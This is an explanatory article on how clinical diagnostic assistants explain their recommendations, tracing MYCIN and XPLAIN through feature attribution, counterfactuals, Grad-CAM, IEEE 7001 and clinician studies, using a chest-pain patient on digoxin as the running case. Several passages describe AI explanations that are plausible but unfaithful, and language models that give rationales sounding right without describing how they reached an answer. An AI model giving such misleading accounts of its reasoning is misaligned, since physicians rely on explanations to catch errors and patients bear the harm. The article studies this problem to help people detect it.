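# Explanation interfaces for clinical AI diagnostic assistants

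## What is an explanation function in a diagnostic assistant, and what is it for?

A diagnostic assistant is software that suggests a diagnosis, a ranked list of diagnoses or a disease probability to a physician, who decides. Some assistants read scans or heart tracings, some calculate a risk from the patient's record, and some take a typed description of the case and reply in prose. The explanation function answers the physician's questions about a recommendation the assistant has made, such as which findings raised the probability or whether a normal test result would have changed the recommendation. Programmers have built such functions since the 1970s, and the main argument for them has changed little. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the group behind the early medical program MYCIN, gives that argument: physicians are morally and legally responsible for what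 they do, so they have to understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate.

Suppose a 58-year-old man with chest pain walks on a treadmill while a machine records his heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG). During exercise, one part of the trace, the ST segment, sinks below the baseline. This sign, called ST depression, usually raises the concern that narrowed arteries are leaving part of the heart muscle short of blood. It has other causes too. For example, the common heart drug digoxin can produce it in someone with healthy arteries. His physician enters the case into a diagnostic assistant, which returns an 80% probability of coronary artery disease.

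Given only that number, she can compare it with her own estimate, or order the next test if her clinic tests everyone above some threshold. If the assistant's percentages are accurate on average, she also knows that about one in five patients with this score do not have the disease, though not whether this man is one of them. But she cannot safely combine the number with what she knows herself. The ST depression should push her estimate above 80% only if the assistant has not already counted it; otherwise she counts it twice. Whether the digoxin on his medication list should pull her estimate below 80% depends on whether the assistant had the list. Once she can ask what went into the number, she can settle both points and then check whatever matters, whether the tracing or the man's tablets.

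In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout, a computer scientist who worked on medical programs at MIT, observed that physicians already ask human consultants whether they considered some factor and how much weight they gave a particular finding. He also gave a reason for explanations that applies more to software than to colleagues: expert programs have a narrow scope, and an explanation can help the user discover that a case lies outside it.

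### Following advice and overriding it

The goal of an explanation function is appropriate reliance, which means following the assistant when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, when people accept incorrect advice, from under-reliance, when they reject correct advice.

To observe either, a researcher needs to know what the physician thought before she saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues. Suppose the physician first thinks the pain comes from the chest wall. If she is right but changes her mind because of the 80%, that is over-reliance; if she keeps her view, it is correct self-reliance. If she is wrong and the arteries have narrowed, changing her mind is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping her view is incorrect self-reliance. The scheme covers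 only cases in which the physician and the assistant initially disagree, so it misses those in which both make the same mistake. This gap matters in diagnosis because a misleading textbook picture may well mislead both.

Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a study of hiring software, includes two kinds of error. A physician risks a commission error, acting on wrong advice, if she books the 58-year-old for an invasive test because the screen showed 80%, without asking what drugs he takes. If the screen had shown 5% and she had sent home a man with narrowed arteries because of it, she would have made an omission error, missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. According to *Artificial intelligence,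 bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine calls a case normal.

Neither error is unusual. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested 120 medical students in their last two years of training on simulated prescriptions. Wrong decision support increased the prescribing errors they missed by 24.5% to 33.3% compared with no support. Correct support reduced the same errors by 38% to 47%, so the students had good reason to rely on it. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken ECG reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

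American law addresses a similar concern. Some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

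*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five motives for explaining: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Acceptance and persuasion are hard to reconcile with appropriate reliance. An explanation that makes physicians more willing to accept advice will also make them more willing to accept wrong advice, unless it somehow persuades only when the advice is good.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

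The reasons an assistant gives can seem sensible even if the diagnosis is wrong or the assistant reached it some other way. But when the assistant shows a diagnosis at 80% and gives reasons, a physician who finds the reasons sensible will tend to conclude that the diagnosis is right and that she has seen how the assistant arrived at it.

The diagnosis is correct if the man has the disease. Correctness is slightly less clear for a probability, because 80% can be a sound estimate for a group but misleading for a member whose arteries are clear. Plausibility is how well a recommendation or explanation agrees with what a physician knows of medicine and of the patient. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the system's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart after finding that many researchers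 conflated them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct, and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

Suppose the explanation for the 58-year-old lists his age, chest pain on exertion, and ST depression during exercise. He has all of these findings, and any cardiology textbook would list them. The explanation also accurately reports that the assistant gave the ST depression a great deal of weight. It is therefore plausible and faithful, but the diagnosis is wrong because his arteries are clear and the ST depression was caused by digoxin, which he takes for an irregular heartbeat. If the physician checks the explanation against the tracing, she will find the ST depression and probably feel reassured. To catch the error, she has to notice that the explanation leaves out the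 digoxin. A colleague who has not read the medication list would find the explanation more plausible than she does, because plausibility depends on what the reader knows.

In a second version of this case, the assistant learned from hospital records in which most patients from one cardiology clinic had coronary disease. This man came through that clinic, and the referral produced most of the 80%, while the ST depression contributed almost nothing. If the screen still lists ST depression as the main reason, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If the man's arteries really have narrowed, nobody will notice the mismatch. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes this combination, in which an explanation is objectively correct although the model reached the same conclusion by another route. The harm comes later, when the same clinic refers someone with a strained chest muscle. That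 patient gets a high probability too, and if he also has some ST depression, the physician gets a false explanation of the error that passes every check she can make at the bedside. Jacovi and Goldberg, discussing a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

A faithful explanation would have listed the referring clinic first. That looks absurd as a medical reason, but it is the most useful thing the screen could show her, because it means the 80% carries little information about this man's heart. He may still have narrowed arteries, and if he does and she sends him home because the reason given for the 80% was bad, she has under-relied on the assistant.

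Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from good results. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, which look sensible only when the answer is right, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since it approximates the model's reasoning and so loses some of it. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use.

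### MYCIN and the replayed rule

Faithfulness was less of a problem for the earliest medical explanation functions. A group at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antimicrobial drugs for infections. It used if-then rules from experts, with a number for the strength of each conclusion. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of a bacterium, to the rules that could determine it, and prompted the physician for the facts those rules required.

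Explanation in MYCIN began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the system's developers, added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that an English version would help justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established about the organism (Gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and displays the rule it is applying: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that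 the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up the chain of reasoning to the next goal, identifying the organism, and HOW moves back down. When the physician asks how the program established the Gram stain, it replies that she provided it in her answer to question 11.

All the rules were built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English by filling in the blanks. During the consultation, it also built a history tree that recorded every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and why any of them failed. The program answered WHY by moving up this tree and HOW by moving down it.

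So the physician read a translation of the rule that had prompted the question, which is about as faithful as an explanation gets. But WHY did not reveal why MYCIN asked one question before another. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey pointed out that MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when someone had entered them. The order of the questions often depended on nothing more than those numbers.

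Swartout based a deeper criticism on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program for dosing digitalis, the family of drugs that includes digoxin. Its explanation routines could print that the program sets a reduction factor to 0.75 when the patient's blood calcium exceeds 10, but they could not print the medical reason. High calcium, like digitalis itself, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can start a dangerous rhythm. The programmer needed this knowledge to write the step, but the computer could carry out the step without it. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

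Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN. One of its rules forbids tetracycline for children under eight, but none of the rules include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. He also reports that physicians often cannot justify rules that they believe and follow, or can do so only slowly and tentatively, so Swartout was asking programs to do something that experts cannot always do.

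Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system in which one program wrote the advisor program. It started from causal facts about the heart and general principles of treatment, such as reducing a drug's dose if something in the patient magnifies its harmful effects, and recorded how each step of the advisor followed from them. When the advisor requested the potassium level and the user typed "why?", it could now explain that low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous rhythm more likely, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low. For the man on the treadmill, replaying the rule would show the physician only that ST depression raised the probability. A justification would add that heart muscle short of blood recovers abnormally after each beat, which may remind the physician that digoxin disturbs the same recovery.

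### After the rules

Both methods depend on steps that a person, or a program working from human knowledge, wrote down in medical terms. A neural network has no such steps. Training adjusts its numerical weights, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the known answers in a set of examples. A computer could log every multiplication that led to the 80%, and the log would be perfectly faithful, but no line in it would correspond to a statement about ST segments. WHY has no rule to translate, and XPLAIN has no design decisions to record, because nobody decided how much ST depression should count. Developers therefore have to construct an approximate explanation separately and demonstrate that it is faithful, whereas MYCIN's explanations were faithful with almost no extra work.

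Physicians now work with two kinds of assistant. One kind, the predictive model, learns from images or patient records and returns a label or a probability, like the 80% for the 58-year-old. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to the end of 2025, including 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three years. The count includes non-diagnostic devices, such as tools for planning radiation therapy, and Lee and Youn caution that an authorised device has not necessarily been adopted.

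Large language models are neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text and generate prose in reply to a typed question. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of OpenEvidence, a service that uses such models to answer clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Between January 2024 and June 2026, it received 271 million queries from about 952,000 clinicians, and 13.9% of the physicians' queries concerned diagnosis. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors.

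If the physician asks a language model why it suspects coronary disease in the 58-year-old, she will get a written rationale that may well include the physiology MYCIN's rules lacked. OpenEvidence also links its answers to published studies, as Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* describes, so she can check the medicine. But she cannot learn from a sound paper on ST depression which details of this man's case led the model to its suggestion, and she may not learn it from the rationale either. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over ones that describe what the model did.

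## What does a physician need to be able to ask?

MYCIN gave its users two commands for asking questions, WHY and HOW. The physician treating the 58-year-old has more than two questions about his 80% figure, and they take different kinds of work to answer. Someone has to analyse the model to explain why the figure is so high. The software may only have to look up its input to tell her whether it included the digoxin. It needs the records of similar patients to tell her how they fared.

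### Seven questions about one patient

She will probably first ask why the assistant suggests coronary disease. A useful answer lists the few findings that changed the probability most, with the man's values and whether each finding raised or lowered it. "ST depression of 2 mm at peak exercise" is specific enough for her to check against the tracing, while "ECG abnormal" is of little use to her. The answer should include findings that lowered the probability, so that she doesn't see only the evidence in favour. If the referral from the cardiology clinic had the largest effect, it comes first in the list.

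Next, she needs to be able to ask why the diagnosis isn't something else, such as chest wall pain. She needs to see the two diagnoses side by side, with the findings that favour one over the other. Tenderness when she presses on his ribs would point to the chest wall, and she needs to know whether the assistant could take it into account. Some assistants calculate only the probability of coronary disease. The remaining 20% then covers every other possible cause of his pain, so the answer to her question should be that the assistant has no figure for chest wall pain.

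The physician may also ask what would have changed the recommendation. A useful answer names a specific change and the resulting number. For example, with a level ST segment and everything else the same, the assistant would have returned 35%. The best changes to show are ones she can check or bring about, such as a repeat test or a corrected medication list. She can't act on being told that the patient would have scored lower at 40, even if it is true. She also has to remember that the 35% is the assistant's output for altered data, not a forecast of what treatment would do to his arteries.

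A physician who asks how certain the assistant is can get two different figures. If the assistant estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, that figure already expresses uncertainty about the diagnosis. The physician may also want to know how stable the estimate is, and whether slightly different training data would have produced 60%. The answer should therefore give a range, report how often patients with scores near 80% turned out to have the disease, and explain what each figure means.

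The physician also needs to ask which data the assistant used and when they were recorded. The answer should show each input with its value, unit, source and time, and list what was missing. For this man the medication list matters most. If the assistant never received it, or received a version from before he started digoxin, she can supply the current list and run the assistant again. If it received the current list but the model gives digoxin no weight, she has to adjust the 80% herself.

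A physician needs to be able to ask what happened with similar patients, including how many there were, in what ways they resembled her patient, how many had the disease and how their physicians established it. The software might report that 40 of 50 similar patients had narrowed arteries. If it matched them on age, sex and ST depression but ignored digoxin, which can also cause ST depression, that figure may not apply to a patient who takes the drug.

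Finally, she may ask whether the system works for patients like this one. The figures come from the system's documentation, but she needs to see how accurate the assistant was in people who, like him, take digoxin, and how many such people the developers tested. If they tested none, she should hear that first.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, has written some of these questions into a standard. IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), covers both physical systems, such as care robots, and software for medical diagnosis. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the standard's five levels of transparency, from minimal to stringent, for each group with a stake in the system, such as users, certifiers and investigators. *Mind The Gap* (Schor,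 Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the levels for users from an August 2021 draft and reports no significant changes in the relevant parts of the published text.

| Level | What the user gets | For the man on the treadmill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | The 80% alone |
| 1 | "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation" | A guide to the assistant's inputs, with example cases |
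| 2 | "interactive training material" | Practice cases to work through before seeing patients |
| 3 | A function that gives a brief, immediate explanation of the system's "most recent activity" | Why it returned 80% just now |
| 4 | The same kind of function for the system's activity "in a given situation" | What it would return for a level ST segment |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An explanation that changes as she adds the digoxin or turns to choosing the next test |

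The wording of level 4 is vague, since "a given situation" could be real or hypothetical. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of the draft, describes the levels more plainly for robots. At level 3 the robot has a "why did you just do that?" function, and at level 4 it has a "what would you do if … ?" function. The user levels are not cumulative, so a developer can offer one without the levels below it.

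Levels 3 and 4 correspond to her questions about why the assistant suggests coronary disease and what would have changed the recommendation. Level 1 might partly cover whether the assistant works for patients like him. None of the definitions mentions certainty, the age of the data or similar patients, although a broad reading of level 5 could include them.

The levels in the table are for non-expert users, whom the standard defines as people who interact with the system briefly or every day. Winfield and colleagues also class end users as non-experts, and count safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses as experts. A physician fits neither group well, because she isn't an expert on the software but knows far more about ST segments than its developers. An explanation simple enough for any user could leave out detail she needs. The standard's definition of transparency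 helps her more, because it requires information in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. Winfield and colleagues also hoped that others would write more specific versions of the standard for fields such as healthcare.

The same definition requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, which comes close to requiring faithfulness. But the standard does not specify a method, and Winfield and colleagues concede that levels 3 and 4 required techniques that were not yet ready for general use. An assessor can easily see that an assistant has a "why" button, but it is much harder to establish whether the button produces the true reason.

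Designers had trouble with the levels for a more basic reason. In late 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build or manage such systems and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of the first three levels in a scenario about either video moderation or loan decisions. Four found the level appropriate as it stood, eleven accepted it under certain conditions, and seven rejected it. Most understood the words but could not tell what to build. One asked how much detail to aim for. Another said he could not judge whether he had provided "accessible information" without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. A third objected that giving rejected loan applicants only a reason would frustrate them, because they need to know what to do next.

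In the survey, 17 of 32 respondents thought level 1 would be easy to provide, while 26 of 32 thought level 5 would be difficult. Neither scenario was medical, and the interviews didn't cover level 4, so the study doesn't establish how well the levels suit a clinic. Still, a hospital that writes only "level 3" into a contract will probably get the supplier's interpretation of it.

### What clinicians asked for

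*Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 41 healthcare workers, including 11 doctors and 26 nurses. For each of two patients, participants read the patient's history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the assistant's suggestion and estimated again. One suggestion came alone, and the other with a written explanation and a chart of past diagnoses that showed the relevant ones in colour.

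The explanation made the advice more influential. With it, participants moved a median of 0.33 of the way from their first estimate to the advice, compared with 0.12 without it. Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 100% and settles on 60% has moved a third of the way. All the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether participants would have resisted bad advice.

Participants moved towards the advice even though many disliked the explanation. They found the chart's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, which hospitals use for their records, confusing. Some complained of too much information and slower decisions. Others wanted information they would normally consider, such as symptoms, test results, family history and the time between visits. Many wanted to know how reliable the suggestion was, and one asked for a reason in "human language" with a percentage.

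Panigutti and colleagues then redesigned the interface. The doctor first sees each patient's risk and can ask for an explanation, a sentence naming the relevant diseases and when the patient had them. She can click further to see a timeline and then the full history, and the codes appear only when she points at a diagnosis. Ten members of the research team judged this version easier to use, but they had no medical background, so the redesign still needed testing with clinicians.

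Certainty also ranked near the top in a study of software that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) started with 17 kinds of explanation, sketched in a questionnaire for future users. They chose two to appear beside the recommendation: the system's certainty and a warning about highly unusual input values. A second screen showed three more: the available inputs, the importance of each input, and simplified rules. Jung then showed a mock-up to four resident physicians and, separately, four intensive-care nurses at a German university hospital, and recorded their discussions and ratings.

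The physicians picked the most detailed list of inputs, with values and recording times, and wanted to decide for themselves whether a value was out of date. The nurses picked the shortest list and doubted they would use the second screen. The physicians also suggested renaming Jung's "outlier warning" to "input warning", because to a clinician an outlier is an abnormal result.

All four physicians wanted the rules removed. Three had rated the rules easy to understand, but the group feared that a few if-then statements would make the system look simpler than it was and teach inexperienced colleagues unvalidated connections. One physician wrote of "false security". Unlike MYCIN's rules, these would only have approximated the model. The physicians preferred the bar chart of importance, though one asked what consequences to draw from it, much as the designer had asked on behalf of the loan applicant.

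Neither group wanted counterfactual explanations, which show a small change to the patient's data that would have changed the prediction. Clinicians in an earlier study by Jung had liked them. The mock-up contained invented data and no patient cases, and all four physicians had already worked on the project. People who are not deciding about a patient have little reason to ask what would change the recommendation, so the groups' response is weak evidence for leaving that question out of an interface.

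Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Ten interviewees wanted useful data such as trends in vital signs, and nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses. Seven asked for short, optional explanations, and six asked for the level of certainty and possible bias. One senior nurse saw little value in length of stay as a reason, since everyone knows that long stays bring complications. Such a reason may accurately reflect why the tool raised the alert without helping her decide what to do.

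The interviewees also saw two correct alerts for which two explanation methods gave different reasons. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, and the second left it out of its three main factors. This did not worry the interviewees much as long as the alerts were accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. Their reasoning makes sense for an alert that prompts an examination, but less sense for the man on the treadmill. His physician can't know in advance that the 80% is correct, and if one method attributes it to the ST depression and another to the referring clinic, she still doesn't know whether it reflects anything about his heart.

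Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for initial trust and less as clinicians become familiar with a tool. Eleven of their 14 interviewees did connect trust with repeated use and consistent performance. But they interviewed each person only once and used an existing model of trust to interpret the answers, so they did not observe the decline. None of the 14 reported experience with an AI-driven tool. A physician who has checked 50 good recommendations may open fewer explanations, but she learns little from ordinary patients about how the tool will perform for a man on digoxin. The explanation should therefore stay available, and the most serious warnings should appear without her asking.

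### Requirements a developer can test

Developers can use these wishes only once someone can check whether the software meets them. The first requirement is that explanations use clinical vocabulary and units, which can take a lot of translation. In one of Panigutti and colleagues' raw explanations for a predicted heart attack, code 414.01 must have a value above 0.375. Their software turns this into a statement that the patient was diagnosed with coronary atherosclerosis at least once in the last two visits.

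The translation is readable but slightly wrong. A diagnosis at the last visit contributes 0.5 to the value, one at the visit before contributes 0.25, and earlier ones contribute less. The software lowers the threshold from 0.375 to 0.25 so that it can be stated simply. A patient whose only such diagnosis came at the second-to-last visit has a value of 0.25, so the sentence applies to him but the original rule does not. A proper test should therefore have physicians who had no role in the development restate the answer correctly, and developers should check over many cases that the sentence matches the calculation.

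The second requirement is that every answer refers to the recommendation the physician actually saw. Suppose she returns to the 80% the next morning, after a pharmacist has added digoxin to the medication list and the supplier has updated the model. If the software explains today's model with today's list, it may give good reasons for a number that never appeared on her screen. To prevent this, the assistant has to store a record at the moment of the recommendation, with:

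- the inputs as it received them, with units, sources and times, and a note of anything missing
- the model version and any settings that affect the output
- the recommendation itself and the time it appeared
- any explanation she saw, and the method that produced it.

Winfield and colleagues describe a similar record for accident investigators. At level 2, a robot logs its inputs, commands and outputs with dates and times. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. A neural network's "reasons" come from an explanation method, so the assistant's record has to name that method. A developer can test the record by changing the patient's data, installing a new model and asking about the old recommendation. The stored inputs and the old model should reproduce the 80%. If an assistant can give different outputs for the same input, the explanation should cover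 the stored output. The record also contains patient data, and the draft standard's example of medical decision support includes a check that the system encrypts such data and limits who can see it.

An answer also has to arrive early enough in the consultation for the physician to read it. Panigutti and colleagues prepared their explanations in advance, and participants still complained that interpreting them took too long. So a test that times only the computer will miss much of the delay. The test should run from the physician's question until she can correctly say what the answer means for the patient, on the clinic's ordinary computers and with a time limit the clinic sets beforehand.

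The physician should also be able to get more detail on request, but the essentials belong on the first screen. Jung warns against putting necessary information only on the second screen, since the nurses would probably never open it. The treadmill patient's physician can look up the full list of inputs, but a missing medication list has to appear next to the 80%. Developers can test this by showing clinicians only the first screen and asking whether anything important is missing from the data.

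Finally, the assistant must say when it cannot answer a question. It should also give the reason, because a physician would act differently on "this model does not use medication lists" than on "no medication list arrived". A blank space is a poor substitute. When there was no problem with the inputs, the physicians in Jung's study wanted the screen to display "No Input Warning", although the nurses preferred it empty. Developers can test this requirement by asking questions they know the assistant can't answer. For example, they might ask a model that predicts only coronary disease how likely a strained chest muscle is, or ask for similar patients on digoxin when the database has none. Any confident answer is a failure, even if a cardiologist would agree with it.

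## How are answers computed for a model that predicts from images or patient data?

The software answers most of the physician's questions by running the model again on altered data or by examining the model's internal numbers. She can easily mistake the result for the answer to a different question.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction, so it addresses her question about why the assistant suggests coronary disease. The usual version is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among partners who contributed different amounts. Here it divides the rise in predicted risk among the findings.

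Suppose the assistant uses only two findings, the man's ST depression and his type of chest pain. It predicts a risk of 0.30 with neither finding, 0.50 with the ST depression alone, 0.40 with the type of pain alone, and 0.80 with both. The ST depression adds 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.50), but 0.40 if it comes second (from 0.40 to 0.80). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The type of pain adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, the whole rise in risk from 0.30 to 0.80.

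With more findings, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all findings, $S$ is any group of them that excludes finding $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model is given only the findings in $S$. The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when finding $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the findings in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$, which is one half for each group in the example.

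According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has all of the Shapley value's formal properties. One of these properties is that the contributions add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Exact Shapley values can be slow to compute because the calculation covers $2^p$ groups for $p$ inputs (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), which is more than a million groups for 20 inputs. Most software therefore uses SHAP, a family of faster methods that usually estimate the values.

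The assistant returns 40% when the ST result is withheld, and would return a different figure, such as 35%, if the input showed a level ST segment. The physician might misread the 0.30 as the amount the risk would fall without the ST depression, and conclude that the assistant would then return 50%. The two findings together raise the risk by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits this extra 0.20 equally between them. A bar chart of the attributions doesn't show this interaction.

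If the assistant also calculates a probability for chest wall pain, that diagnosis gets its own attributions, a result that *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) derives from Shapley's axioms. Tenderness over the ribs might lower the probability of coronary disease by 0.05 and raise the probability of chest wall pain by 0.25.

#### The comparison group

Most models can't run if the ST result is missing. To calculate a prediction without it, the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes. Someone has to choose those patients, or a single reference value, and this choice of baseline affects every attribution. Being 58 probably raises the man's predicted risk if the developers compare him with adults whose average age is 45, but probably lowers it if they compare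 him with cardiology patients whose average age is 70.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a case in which changing the baseline from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input. Each baseline corresponds to a different question, so the paper doesn't treat the disagreement as an error, but it says researchers should state which baseline they used. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that patient data seldom has a neutral baseline. A blood pressure of zero, for example, is not neutral. The physician's screen should therefore name the comparison group, such as "compared with patients referred for an exercise test".

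#### Inputs that go together

Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Consider the version of the case in which the assistant relies on the referring clinic and ignores the ST segment. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every patient from the cardiology clinic has ST depression and no other patient does. The model returns 0.80 for the clinic's patients and averages 0.30 across all patients.

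If the software fills in unknown values without regard to the known ones, the clinic gets the full 0.50 and the ST depression gets nothing, which describes the model accurately. The software could instead fill in unknown values only from patients who share the known ones. Anyone with ST depression then comes from the clinic, so the ST depression alone raises the prediction to 0.80. Each input now gets 0.25, and the screen gives half the credit to a finding that the model never uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two calculations can differ by any factor when inputs are perfectly correlated.

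Filling in values independently also has a drawback, because it gives the model patients who don't exist, such as someone from this clinic with a level ST segment. The training data included nobody like that, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Still, the independent version is better for a physician who wants to find out whether the assistant relies on something absurd, because the other version can make it look as if the assistant relies on a medically sensible input instead.

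Neither version identifies a medical cause. An attribution describes the model's arithmetic, and the physician has to interpret it medically. The ST depression gets 0.30 whether it came from narrowed arteries or from digoxin. Nitroglycerin tablets might well raise the predicted risk, because doctors prescribe them for the chest pain of coronary disease, but stopping the tablets would not protect the patient.

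### Counterfactuals and what-if queries

The physician can learn what would have changed the recommendation by changing a value herself and rerunning the model. This what-if query needs no approximation, since the answer is the model's own output. If she adds digoxin to the medication list and the 80% doesn't change, she knows that the drug doesn't affect the model's output for this patient.

A counterfactual explanation leaves the search to the software. It looks for the smallest change to the patient's data that would have produced a different recommendation:

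$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le t, \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{s_j}$$

The man's data are $x$, the altered data are $x'$, and $f$ is the model. The threshold $t$ might be 0.50 if the clinic orders the next test for everyone above that. The distance $d$ adds up the changes, each divided by the typical spread $s_j$ of that input among patients, so that the program can compare ten years of age with a millimetre of ST depression. Programs often replace the condition with a penalty for staying above the threshold, then adjust $x'$ in small steps until the sum of the distance and the penalty stops falling.

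The formula allows the program to invent a patient who could not exist. Suppose the man has smoked since he was 18, so his record shows 40 years of smoking. The nearest solution might change only his age, reducing it to 36. The assistant would then report that it would not have recommended the test for a 36-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. This can happen because the program treats age and years of smoking as separate numbers, and each is within its usual range.

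Developers can prevent this by fixing his age, linking inputs that depend on each other and allowing changes only to findings that a physician could recheck. Someone has to write these constraints from medical knowledge, much as MYCIN's developers wrote rules, and the problem can still occur wherever a constraint is missing.

There are usually several possible counterfactuals, so it is better to show two or three than only one. A level ST segment might bring the model's estimate for the man to 35%, and pain that worsens when he presses on his chest might bring it to 45%. If the screen shows only the ST segment, she may not realise that a few more questions about the pain could matter as much as another tracing.

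Images need an extra step, because changing one pixel has no clinical meaning. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for physicians, gives the example of a high-risk mammogram redrawn with a smaller or smoother lesion until the model classifies it as low-risk. Usually a second network draws the new picture. The radiologist then has to judge whether the picture is realistic and whether the network changed anything besides the lesion.

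### Saliency maps

Suppose the man also has a chest X-ray, which another assistant classifies as showing an enlarged heart. The inputs are now thousands of pixels, so a list of their attributions would be useless. A saliency map instead shows the attributions as a coloured overlay on the image. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods for producing these maps, works on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect patterns.

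The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps. Each grid has high values where a particular learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM asks how much the score for "enlarged heart" would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly. It calculates this gradient for every cell and takes the average, which gives one weight for the whole grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

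Here $y^c$ is the score for finding $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in one cell of grid $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. Grad-CAM then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Finally, the software stretches this grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

*Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, used grids 14 cells wide and 14 high, so the maps look like soft blobs. The method drops negative values because they probably belong to other categories, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. This is a loss for physicians, because the map leaves out any evidence against the finding.

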